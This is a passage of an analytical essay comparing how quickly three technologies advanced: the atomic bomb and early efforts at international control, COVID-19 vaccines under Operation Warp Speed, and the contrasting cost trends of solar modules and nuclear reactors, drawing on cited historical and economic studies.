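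The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. Germany had first-rate physicists, fission had been discovered there, and the United States had little reliable intelligence about what followed. But according to Gosling, the German programme never got past the laboratory and had foundered by mid-1942, around the time American leaders were committing to large plants. Alsos, an Allied intelligence mission, established this in 1944.

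The Manhattan Project carried on, and in autumn 1944 its leaders moved more scientists to Los Alamos, the laboratory designing the bomb, while an air force unit trained to drop it. In April 1945, two weeks before Germany surrendered, Groves (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the bomb's purpose was to win the present war more quickly, and that the United States would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. Japan had no atomic bomb programme that threatened the United States, but Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's view that project leaders had become fixed on stopping Japan with a display of destruction.

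Many of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), a memorandum by seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, called this fear the compelling reason for working so fast. The seven had worried about German progress until the last day of the war in Europe, so the intelligence from 1944 had either not reached them or not reassured them.

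By the time the evidence arrived, the United States had built or nearly built most of the plants, was still fighting Japan, and expected the Soviet Union to become a nuclear rival. Fear of Germany had started the race, but stopping it would have required leaders to give up a weapon they now wanted for other reasons. The same evidence might have had more effect in 1942, before they had spent the money.

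### The response window

How long people had to respond to the bomb depended on how early they saw it coming. Szilard had ten years from his 1935 warnings, and physicists who followed the research had a little over six years from spring 1939. Senior American officials had four years from the British report of July 1941. In December 1942, Bush predicted that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945, and he was off by only a few weeks. Almost everyone else learned of the bomb from the news about Hiroshima.

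Franck and colleagues saw no technical defence against nuclear weapons. Protection had to come from international agreement or, failing that, from scattering cities and industry across the country. Either would take years, yet proposals for international control came late:

| Date | Event | Time from first use |
|---|---|---|
| July 1944 | Chicago scientists propose an international organisation to prevent nuclear conflict | 13 months before |
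| September 1944 | Bush and Conant urge international agreements | 10 months before |
| June 1945 | Franck Report | 8 weeks before |
| March 1946 | Acheson-Lilienthal report | 7 months after |
| June 1946 | Baruch Plan | 10 months after |
| August 1949 | First Soviet test | 4 years after |
| August 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 18 years after |
| July 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Almost 23 years after |

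More than five of the six and a half years had therefore passed before anyone made the first of these proposals. In September 1944 Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, also rejected Bohr's proposal for openness about atomic research. Later that month Bush and Conant warned that other countries could catch up with the United States and Britain within three or four years. Franck and colleagues gave a similar estimate, and the Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. The Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Time Capsule* (2005) called their warnings about the spread of nuclear weapons prescient.

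Franck and colleagues wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement and start an arms race by the next morning. The committee advising the government on the bomb rejected the proposal because the device might fail and a demonstration might not persuade Japan to surrender. By early 1946 the two bombings had killed about 210,000 people.

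The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published as *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), proposed that an international agency run the dangerous activities itself and leave other nuclear research free. It argued that only policing national programmes, each bound by little more than a promise not to build weapons, offered little hope of security. Bernard Baruch turned the proposal into the official American plan and added penalties that no country could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs in stages as international controls came into force. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first and insisted on keeping its veto. Neither side changed its position in six months of talks, and by early 1947 the plan had effectively failed.

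The treaties that eventually passed did much less. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The 1968 treaty was meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, while the five that already had them kept their arsenals. By then the bomb was a lasting state risk, and these treaties reduced that risk but did not end it.

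### Would a slower project have allowed international control?

A slower project might have left the bomb unfinished when the war ended. Groves could spend $2.2 billion on untested processes because wartime secrecy kept almost all of Congress out of the decision. In peacetime he would have had to justify the cost openly, which could have delayed the bomb for years. Talks during that time would have avoided the main Soviet complaint of 1946, that the United States could use its monopoly to pressure other countries into accepting its terms. Without Hiroshima as proof, other governments would have had to invest in a weapon that might not work, so Franck and colleagues expected them to enter the race only reluctantly.

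But governments made little use of the time they had. Roosevelt and Churchill rejected openness about the bomb almost a year before Hiroshima, and the 1946 talks stalled more than two years before the Soviet test. The arguments over inspection, penalties and the veto came from mistrust between the United States and the Soviet Union, which delaying the bomb would not have removed. Soviet physicists had understood the basic science by 1940, and Soviet spies had been sending information about the American project since 1942. If the United States alone had slowed down, it might have lost much of its lead and still faced a Soviet bomb.

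Franck and colleagues didn't ask for slower development. If control proved impossible, they wanted the United States to keep working on the bomb but delay the first demonstration, so that the American lead would grow before the race began. They conceded that a delay could backfire if the public wouldn't fund the work without seeing a result, or if secrecy made other countries more suspicious.

A delay of a few months would probably have had little effect on international control, though it could have changed how the war with Japan ended. A delay of several years would have been more likely to affect international control, but only if the Soviet programme had also slowed and both governments had started talking before either had a bomb. The United States and Britain could have begun such talks in 1944, but chose to keep the project secret from their Soviet ally.

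## COVID-19 vaccines: a protective technology developed in under a year

In 2020, governments paid for several unproven approaches at once, as the United States had done with the atomic bomb, but this time to develop a technology that protects people. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January. A British hospital gave the first dose of a tested vaccine outside a clinical trial on 8 December. Speed here means the time between those two events, which was 332 days.

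Earlier vaccines took far longer. *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, puts the usual time at ten years or more. The mumps vaccine, often cited as the previous record, took about four years in the 1960s. The first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019, 14 years after researchers showed that it protected monkeys and five years after the start of the epidemic in which they tested it.

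| Date | Event | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| 15 May | US government announces Operation Warp Speed | 125 |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer start their large final trials | 198 |
| 9 November | Pfizer announces that its vaccine works | 303 |
| 8 December | First vaccination outside a trial, in Britain | 332 |
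| 11 December | US regulator authorises Pfizer's vaccine | 335 |
| 18 December | US regulator authorises Moderna's vaccine | 342 |

Designing a vaccine took almost none of this time. Moderna and its government partners settled on their design two days after the sequence came out. Human trials were under way for 238 of the 303 days between the sequence's release and the first results.

### Why it took less than a year

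Earlier research saved the most time, probably several years. The Moderna and Pfizer vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, in this case the spike protein that the virus uses to enter human cells. A vaccinated person's cells make the spike, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Manufacturers don't have to grow the virus, and they can target a new virus by changing the instructions.

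Researchers had spent decades making mRNA vaccines work. Injected mRNA used to provoke an immune reaction against itself. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that altering one of its chemical building blocks largely prevented this. Other researchers developed tiny fat droplets that carry the fragile molecule into cells. The coronavirus spike protein also changes shape when it binds to a cell, and antibodies against the later shape protect poorly. Scientists working on MERS, a related coronavirus, reported in 2017 that two small changes lock the spike in its original shape. Moderna and Pfizer used both changes in their 2020 vaccines.

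These advances were not equally important. AstraZeneca's vaccine left out the two changes and still had an efficacy of about 70% in its first results. The German company CureVac used mRNA without the altered building block, and its vaccine had an efficacy of only 48%, although newer variants were also spreading during its trial. The lack of an HIV vaccine after four decades of well-funded research shows how much depends on prior knowledge.

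High infection rates probably saved the next largest amount of time. A vaccine trial ends when enough participants have caught the disease to compare the vaccinated and placebo groups. In Pfizer's trial, 162 people who received a placebo fell ill, against 8 in a vaccinated group of about the same size, so the efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95%. Suppose a trial needs 160 cases in a placebo group of 20,000. If 0.4% of that group falls ill each month, the trial takes two months, but at a tenth of that rate it takes 20 months. Companies got results in 2020 because the pandemic was out of control, while researchers testing a vaccine against a rarer disease may wait years.

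Overlapping the trial phases saved some months. Phase 1 tests safety in a few dozen people, phase 2 tests doses and immune responses in up to several hundred, and phase 3 tests protection in thousands. Companies normally pause between phases because each costs more than the last. In GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), one company reported reviewing its phase 2 data in three weeks instead of the usual six months. Every company that had started phase 3 by January 2021 did so before finishing phase 1. At least half also began human trials before completing certain animal studies, relying partly on results from earlier vaccines of the same type.

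Fast regulatory review saved perhaps eight months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted Pfizer an emergency authorisation for its vaccine three weeks after the company applied. The FDA accepted a median of two months of safety data after the second dose, whereas a full licence usually requires at least six. Pfizer received its full licence in August 2021, eight months after the emergency authorisation.

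Building factories before the trial results were in cost a great deal of public money. It meant that doses were ready when the FDA authorised the vaccines, though it didn't make the trials any faster.

### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed was a partnership between the US health and defence departments. It aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, and the two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. Officials chose six vaccines of three types. To qualify, a vaccine had to be able to start phase 3 trials between July and November 2020, and its maker had to show that it could produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. Inside Government Contracts (2022) reported that the government renamed the programme and then dissolved it at the end of 2021.

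Governments can support a new vaccine with push funding, which pays for trials and factories whether or not the vaccine succeeds. They can also use pull funding, which pays for the result, for example through a promise to buy doses if the regulator authorises them. Pfizer's American contract was entirely pull funding, with $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, payable only after authorisation and delivery. Moderna received both kinds, with nearly $1 billion for development and about $1.5 billion for its first 100 million doses.

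With pull funding, the company bears the loss if its vaccine fails, so it has a reason to drop a weak candidate early. But it has to raise the money first. Pfizer could do that, but Novavax, a small company that had never brought a vaccine to market, could not have paid for large trials and factories by itself. Pull funding can also give companies too little reason to build quickly, because a company paid $19.50 a dose earns the same in September as in March unless the contract rewards early delivery. Push funding solves both problems, but taxpayers bear the losses and officials have to pick the projects.

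Pfizer finished first without American development money, although its German partner, BioNTech, received up to €375 million from the German government. Warp Speed therefore probably contributed more by adding a second vaccine within a week and increasing supply than by bringing forward the first authorisation.

Paying for factories early can be worthwhile even if most of the vaccines fail. Suppose there are six candidates, each with an independent 25% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.75^6, or about 82%. A factory costs $1 billion and takes six months to build. The government can wait for the trial results and build one factory for a vaccine that works, or build a factory for each candidate during the trials.

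| Strategy | Average cost | Chance of a vaccine | Wait for doses after the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build one factory after the results | $0.8 billion | 82% | 6 months |
| Build six factories during the trials | $6 billion | 82% | None |

On average, four or five of the six early factories turn out to be useless. Building early costs $5.2 billion more and brings vaccines forward by an average of 4.9 months (82% of six months). It pays off if having a vaccine one month sooner is worth more than about $1.05 billion, or about 0.06% of monthly US economic output in 2020.

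The last factory is the hardest to justify because it saves time only if the sixth candidate works and the other five fail, which has about a 6% chance of happening. Even so, it pays for itself if a month saved is worth more than about $2.6 billion. Additional factories also increase supply when several vaccines succeed, a benefit the example does not include.

The weakest assumption is that the vaccines would succeed or fail independently. All six Warp Speed vaccines targeted the spike protein, so they could all have failed if that had been the wrong target. Choosing three types of vaccine protected only against problems confined to one type. The FDA eventually authorised four of the six.

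### What did not speed up

Phase 3 trials required waiting that more money could not eliminate. Participants needed two doses three or four weeks apart and then time to develop immunity, after which enough of them had to be exposed to the virus. Companies shortened this stage by recruiting tens of thousands of people in places with many infections, but it still took about three and a half months.

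Manufacturing was slow as well. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses to the US government, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March. Most of the world's vaccine factories were already busy before the pandemic, and plants that could fill and seal sterile vials were scarce. One manufacturer told GAO that supplies that used to arrive within a week were taking 4 to 12 weeks. The government gave vaccine makers priority on 18 supply contracts, sent army engineers to oversee factory construction and requested 16 defence staff to help with quality control.

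Rushing the trials may have reduced the supply of doses. One company told GAO that it had not taken time to find the smallest effective dose, and might be giving people more vaccine than they needed. If half the dose had worked as well, the same amount of vaccine could have protected twice as many people.

Poorer countries waited longest for vaccines. COVAX, an international scheme to buy vaccines and share them fairly, aimed to cover 20% of people in the poorer countries it served by the end of 2021. But rich countries had bought much of the early supply, and some manufacturers did not deliver what they had promised COVAX. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 8 December 2021, 68.8% of people in high-income countries had received a full course of vaccine, compared with 3.6% in low-income countries.

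### Estimates of deaths prevented

Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year of use. They fitted a model of the pandemic to excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. When they reran the model without vaccines, deaths over the year rose from 11.6 million to 31.4 million. Fitting the model to officially reported COVID-19 deaths gave a lower estimate of 14.4 million deaths prevented, because many countries failed to record a large share of their deaths.

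Both figures assume that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines. But many countries reopened because most adults had been vaccinated, and without vaccines they would probably have kept more restrictions. Fewer people would then have died than in the model, but more schools and businesses would have been closed. For part of the 19.8 million, the actual benefit of vaccines was therefore freedom from restrictions rather than prevented deaths.

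Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved*, criticise earlier work for relying on strong assumptions and leaving out uncertainty. Their own estimate is far lower, at about 2.5 million deaths prevented up to October 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, as HealthDay (2025) reported. That is one death prevented for every 5,400 doses, against one for every 280 in the estimate by Watson and colleagues. Later doses would have prevented fewer deaths each because most people already had some immunity, but that can't explain why the total over almost four years is lower than Watson and colleagues' total for the first year. The rest of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about how deadly the virus was and how many people would have caught it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without vaccines, so the true number remains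 uncertain by several million.

*Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) used an extended version of the same model to estimate the effect of starting vaccination on 20 April 2020, 100 days after the sequence came out. The earlier start would have prevented a further 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021, or about 36,000 for each of the 232 days gained. This assumes that restrictions stayed as they were and that each country's rollout went as it did in reality, only earlier, so factories would have had to be ready in April 2020. If governments had used the earlier start to lift restrictions sooner, it would have prevented 5.8 million deaths and cut restrictions by 12,600 days in total across countries.

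Low-income countries account for only about 260,000 of the 8.3 million in the main scenario because they still wait for supplies. Adding enough manufacturing capacity and better health systems raises the global total to 11 million.

### The case for speed in an emergency

The estimates differ widely, but they still support spending money on speed. Barnsley and colleagues value the life-years gained from the earlier start at $14.35 trillion, or about $62 billion a day. Even if the true benefit were a tenth of that, starting just over two days earlier would have been worth the $13 billion committed to Warp Speed by the end of 2020. One of the study's funders was the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which promotes the 100-day goal, but the conclusion would change only if this had biased the result enormously.

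The pandemic was a state risk, since every extra month without a vaccine meant more deaths. The vaccines added little new danger. Early American monitoring found 11.1 cases of severe allergic reaction per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million for Moderna's. Other rare side effects, including heart inflammation (mostly in young men), emerged after millions of people had been vaccinated. A slower trial would probably have missed these too. If a side effect occurs in one person in 100,000, a trial that vaccinates 20,000 people has about an 18% chance of including at least one case, however long it runs.

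The speed had drawbacks. The first large trials generally left out children and pregnant women, so doctors had to advise these groups with little evidence. But regulators still required large trials to show whether the vaccines worked. Most of the time saved came from removing waits, and officials could stop using a vaccine if it proved harmful. There is no such chance to correct a mistake with an atomic bomb, which is one reason to speed up protective technologies before dangerous ones.

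### Vaccines within 100 days

SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012 showed that coronaviruses could jump from animals to humans and kill, so the response window was about 17 years for a coronavirus pandemic in general and a few weeks for the virus that causes COVID-19. Governments had reported more than 1.5 million deaths by the time the first vaccinations began.

The 100 Days Mission, which CEPI proposed in 2021 and the G7 and G20 countries support, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of recognising a new threat. For vaccines, this means being authorised for emergency use and ready for large-scale production. On day 100 in 2020, Moderna's first small trial had been running for five weeks. To meet the goal, scientists would therefore have to do most of the work before an outbreak, by testing prototype vaccines against each dangerous family of viruses. Regulators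 might also have to accept a measurement such as antibody levels as evidence of protection, because there would be no time to wait for trial participants to become infected. For a new virus, however, nobody may know what level is enough to protect people.

The target is still out of reach in many areas, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). Its scorecard lists only three vaccines, against Ebola, Rift Valley fever and mpox, that moved into a later trial phase since the previous edition. Research funding for priority diseases other than COVID-19 fell by 29% in the 2024 financial year. Spending on H5N1 bird flu, which has spread through American poultry and dairy cattle, was $50 million, about as much as SARS and MERS received before 2020. More encouragingly, funding for technologies that can be used against many diseases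 rose by 21%, but the US government was their largest funder.

That support has since shrunk. In May 2025 the US government revoked a contract worth nearly $600 million for Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. In August the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It let a few late-stage contracts finish but said it would start no new mRNA projects under the programme. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said these vaccines don't protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that the money would go to safer and broader types. Scientists called the government's safety and efficacy claims factually incorrect, Science News reported in *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases*. The 95% efficacy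 in the 2020 trials supports the scientists, although protection against infection faded and new variants partly evaded it.

Private development of mRNA products continued. The FDA declined to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine early in 2026, then changed course, and its advisers unanimously backed the vaccine in June, according to Alvarado (2026), in *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*. The FDA had approved it by mid-August, but Pecci (2026), in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle*, warned that distrust of mRNA could limit its use. Alvarado and Fidler (2026), in *Cancer vaccine win restores Wall Street’s faith in Moderna*, reported that good news about a cancer vaccine added $45 billion to Moderna's market value in one day that month. These products help maintain factories and expertise that would be useful in a pandemic. But they have large, predictable markets, whereas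 a vaccine against a virus that may never spread has almost no market, so its development still depends on governments.

AI has had a measurable effect on at least one part of vaccine design, the choice of strains for flu vaccines. The vaccines have to match the strains that will circulate months later. VaxSeer, an AI system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chose better strains than the World Health Organization in 9 of 10 past seasons, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat. Because the test used historical data, it doesn't show how many illnesses the system would prevent. CEPI is also building an AI platform to find promising vaccines sooner.

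Vaccine design took two days in 2020, so speeding it up would have saved little time. AI could save more if it helped regulators judge whether a vaccine protects people without waiting for infections. Researchers at Oxford and the Ellison Institute are using it to look for immune measurements that predict protection. Similar tools could also help someone engineer a pathogen. Recent assessments cited by the secretariat found that almost one in four leading biological AI tools raised immediate concerns about misuse. If AI makes pathogens faster to design while vaccines still need months of trials and manufacturing, there will be less time to respond.

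## Solar panels and nuclear reactors: subsidies, repetition and regulation

Governments sped up COVID-19 vaccines partly by promising to buy them, and similar promises helped make solar panels cheap over several decades. Governments also backed nuclear reactors, but in the United States and France reactors became more expensive to build. Speed here means how much the cost per watt of generating capacity falls each year, after inflation.

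A watt of solar capacity produces less electricity than a watt of nuclear capacity, because a panel reaches full output only in strong sun while a reactor runs day and night. Cost trends are therefore easier to compare than cost levels.

### The cost records

A solar module is the panel itself, without wiring or installation. According to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, modules cost $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, a fall of about 12% a year. Shaw's *The factors shaping Chinese module prices* (2026) reports that Chinese modules fell to between $0.07 and $0.09 per watt in 2024 and 2025. Manufacturers were selling below cost, so part of the recent fall came from their losses rather than better technology. pv magazine's *China PV module prices expected to hit $0.12/W in H2* (2026) forecast a partial recovery after China ended a tax rebate on exports.

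Modules are now a small part of the cost of a solar plant. A complete large plant cost $0.69 per watt in 2024, pv magazine reported, and modules at Chinese prices made up only about 13% of that. Electricity from new solar plants cost $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, the same as in 2024, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026).

Reactor costs are usually measured as overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in one night, with no interest during construction. According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, the cost of American reactors rose from roughly $1 per watt in the 1960s to nearly $11 for plants completed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The trends in the table come from *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* by Liu, He and colleagues (2025). The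 figure for Vogtle, a plant in Georgia, comes from Liu's seminar talk *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*. Deep Policy Lab's *Nature Comment* (2025) cites the French Court of Auditors for Flamanville 3.

| Country | Trend in overnight cost | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Rose about tenfold from the 1960s to the 2000s | Vogtle: about $15 per watt |
| France | At least doubled over the same period | Flamanville 3: over $10 per watt |
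| South Korea | Fell as the country made more parts itself | Little independently verified data |
| China | Halved by the early 2000s, then roughly stable | Little independently verified data |

### The learning rate

In 1936 the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building an aircraft falls in a regular way as the total number built grows. Wright's law is

C = C₁ × x^(−b)

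Here C₁ is the cost at the start, x is cumulative production as a multiple of the starting amount, and b measures how strongly cost responds. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%. After four doublings, cumulative production is 16 times the starting amount and unit cost has fallen by 59%, to 0.8⁴, or 41%, of what it was. Because the formula doesn't include time, this fall takes four years in an industry that doubles its cumulative production every year and forty years in one that takes a decade to double.

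Cumulative solar capacity grew from 0.3 megawatts in 1976 to about 579,000 in 2019, which is nearly 21 doublings. The learning rate averages about 20% across published studies. Our World in Data's start and end prices imply about 24%, although its own calculation gives 19.3% because of an error in the last step. The difference compounds with each doubling, so at exactly 20%, a module would have cost about $1 per watt in 2019 instead of $0.38.

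A learning rate can also be negative. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) estimated a rate of −115% for 107 American reactors, meaning that the cost per watt rose by 115% with each doubling of total capacity.

### Does more production cause lower costs?

Suppose the cost of a product falls by 10% a year for reasons unrelated to production, while cumulative production doubles every two years. A learning curve fitted to the data will show a learning rate of 19% (1 − 0.9²), even though producing more has no effect on cost. A government that subsidised extra production to lower the cost would waste its money.

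Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, describe several ways this can happen. Customers buy more when prices fall, so low costs can cause high production. Advances in other industries can also lower costs. Allowing for a steady trend over time would normally separate these effects, but when production grows exponentially, experience and time rise together so closely that economists can't distinguish the two in the data. The economist William Nordhaus shows in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* that estimated learning rates will generally be too high as a result.

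American weapons production in the Second World War offers a better test, because the war determined how much the army ordered and production fell as well as rose. Ford's output of one model of armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling. Lafond and colleagues combined records like these with cost data on more than 500 military products. They found that experience and the outside trend each explained about half of the average fall in cost, though results varied widely between products.

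If the same split applied to a technology with a 20% learning rate, each doubling would itself cut costs by only about 11%. The difference matters a great deal for a subsidy. If each doubling cuts costs by 20%, a technology that costs four times as much as its rival must reach 74 times its current cumulative production to catch up. At 11%, it must reach about 5,500 times, unless the outside trend also lowers its cost.

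### What made solar modules cheap

Another way to find causes is to build an engineering model of a product's cost. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) did this for solar modules in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*. Their model calculates a module's cost from its materials, efficiency and factory size. They applied it to 1980, 2001 and 2012. Between the first and last of those years, the cost fell from $29.07 to $1.08 per watt in 2015 dollars.

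No single change dominated. Modules converted 8% of sunlight into electricity in 1980 and 15.2% in 2012, and this improvement accounted for 23% of the fall. Cheaper glass, metal pastes and other non-silicon materials accounted for 21%, and cheaper silicon for 16%. Manufacturers also used less silicon, by slicing wafers less than half as thick and wasting less, which accounted for 14%. Larger wafers and larger factories contributed 11% each, and fewer defective products 7%.

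Kavlak and colleagues then traced these changes to the human activities behind them. They attributed 59% of the fall to public and private research, 22% to economies of scale and only 7% to learning by doing, which they define as gradual improvement through routine production. Much of the rest came from the chip industry, whose rejected wafers solar companies used for years. So most of the fall shown by solar's learning curve came from sources other than learning on the factory floor. Scale became more important later, when a typical factory's yearly output grew from 13 megawatts in 2001 to 1,000 in 2012.

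Demand subsidies encouraged several of these activities at once. Germany's feed-in tariff, introduced in 2000, guaranteed solar developers a price for their electricity, and other governments required power companies to buy a minimum share of their electricity from renewable sources. Like the advance orders for vaccines, these policies paid only for results.

Kavlak and colleagues estimate that market-building policies caused about 60% of the fall in cost. They add together economies of scale (22%), learning by doing (7%) and half of the 59% attributed to research, because they assume that companies did half of the effective research. Private research is therefore counted in both the research share and the policy share. If private research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the policy share would be about a third.

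Both figures count all the gains from scale and learning by doing as effects of the policies. Some companies would probably have expanded without subsidies, so 60% looks too high. Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objects that the method overlooks chance encounters between people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. The figures describe how costs actually fell, and a government can't use them to predict how much the same subsidy would achieve for another technology.

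### What made reactors expensive

Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose for all four of the standard American reactor designs with the most capacity, although the nuclear industry had expected repetition to make standard designs cheaper. For three of the four designs, the first plant was the cheapest. Plants with the same reactor still differed because companies adapted them to each site and changed them during construction.

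Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the rise in reactor costs came from indirect expenses such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. Reactor parts, materials and construction labour accounted for the rest. A US Department of Energy database lists causes including new safety rules, design changes after work had started, inspections that took up managers' time, and low morale.

To separate such causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017:

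| Cause | Approximate share of the rise |
|---|---|
| Safety inspections and procedures that slowed work on site | 30% |
| Design changes and other research and development | 30% |
| Lost productivity not directly required by safety rules | 40% |

The main design change was a cooling system that relies on natural air flow and needs less action from operators in an emergency. It required a separate steel shell, five times as thick as the old one. Lost productivity often came from poor organisation. In interviews from the earlier period, construction workers reported being unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked materials or tools, worked in overcrowded areas or waited for other crews. At recent American sites, workers installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed.

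The 30% for safety procedures applies only to the containment building, which made up 3% to 4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. The figure is often quoted as if it applied to whole reactors. The categories also overlap. The new cooling system was itself a safety improvement, and changing rules may have contributed to low morale, so safety requirements in the broad sense could explain well over 30% of the rise in the building's cost. The study gives no equivalent figure for the whole plant.

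Delay adds interest, which overnight costs leave out. If a company borrows at 8% and spends evenly during construction, interest adds about 22% to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and about 64% to one that takes 12. American construction times rose from 40–60 months for plants completed in the 1960s to 150–200 months by the late 1970s, according to Pielke. Chinese state-owned companies typically finish in five to six years and borrow at about 3.5%, so interest adds around 10%.

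### How far regulation is to blame

The case against regulation rests largely on what followed the Three Mile Island accident. *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, points out that about a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time, and that delays and costs for those plants then rose sharply. When rules changed partway through a project, builders sometimes had to tear out finished work and redo it.

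But American costs had been rising before the accident, as Liu notes. France had a central regulator and tried hard to standardise. Its costs stayed fairly stable within each design but jumped when the industry moved to larger, more complicated reactors, a pattern that regulation alone doesn't explain.

Countries where costs rose less are the best evidence that reactors don't have to become more expensive. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, covers 349 reactors in seven countries, including South Korea. It found much milder increases in many countries than in the United States, and some decreases, and concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend". In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (2016), Koomey, Hultman and Grubler argue that the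 study used data selectively and ignored problems with the French figures. They also object to its use of overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction and so make slow projects look cheaper than they were. These are serious objections to the exact trends, but including interest is unlikely to reverse the contrast with the United States, because construction there was so slow.

Liu and colleagues argue that China's reactor costs fell mainly because domestic suppliers replaced foreign ones. Some Chinese-made components cost half as much as imports. Stable rules, cheap loans and steady orders also helped. Replacing foreign suppliers would help less in countries such as the United States and France, which already made most of their own parts. China paid more for its first reactors of a safer generation, which it introduced after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan.

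The evidence points more strongly to changes to rules and designs during construction than to strict rules themselves. None of these studies measures how strict each country's rules were, so they can't show how much a looser but equally stable system would save.

The effect of public opposition is even harder to isolate, and the cost studies don't estimate it separately. In the 1970s Americans argued over radiation and the hot water that plants released. The long halt in new projects after Three Mile Island dispersed the experience builders had gained. Opposition can lead to stricter rules, and costly delays can create more opposition.

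### Size, repetition and steady demand

A gigawatt of capacity takes about 2.5 million 400-watt solar panels or one large reactor. A solar manufacturer can correct a fault in the next batch, while a reactor builder may wait years for the next plant, by which time many of the workers have left. The 107 American reactors amount to fewer than seven doublings from the first, compared with nearly 21 for solar since 1976. Even with the same learning rate, reactor costs would therefore have fallen much less.

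Repetition helps only if the product stays similar, and reactor designs, sites and rules kept changing. Repetition also requires steady orders. Feed-in tariffs gave solar companies a reason to build large factories, and China's growing electricity market did the same for makers of reactor parts. Losing public consent can have wider effects for nuclear power than for solar, because an accident at one reactor can change the rules for reactors everywhere, while neighbours who block a solar farm stop only that project.

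Companies developing small modular reactors hope to gain some of solar's advantages by making small, identical units in factories, but factory production alone may not be enough. The design used at Vogtle already included large prefabricated sections. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that these did not raise productivity above earlier levels, partly because workers still had to weld, pipe and wire them on site.

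### The effect on climate and nuclear risk

The world has had a long time to respond to climate change. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, and the harm builds up gradually because warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. Cutting yearly emissions delays any given level of warming, which leaves more time to replace the remaining fossil fuels.

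IRENA estimates that renewables avoided about 8.4 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, when world emissions were roughly 40 gigatonnes a year. If the world could emit another 400 gigatonnes before passing some temperature limit, it would reach that limit in ten years at the current rate, and in about 8.3 years without renewables. Solar's own contribution is smaller, because the 8.4 gigatonnes include hydropower and wind. The estimate also depends on what would have generated the electricity otherwise. But solar is growing quickly. According to IRENA, the world added more than 500 gigawatts of it in 2025, almost as much as it had in total in 2019.

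These estimates are in tonnes and years. None of the cost studies converts them into a change in the chance of a global catastrophe, which would also depend on how strongly the climate responds and how well societies cope. Still, making solar panels cheap sooner would have helped, because they reduced a growing danger and introduced little new danger.

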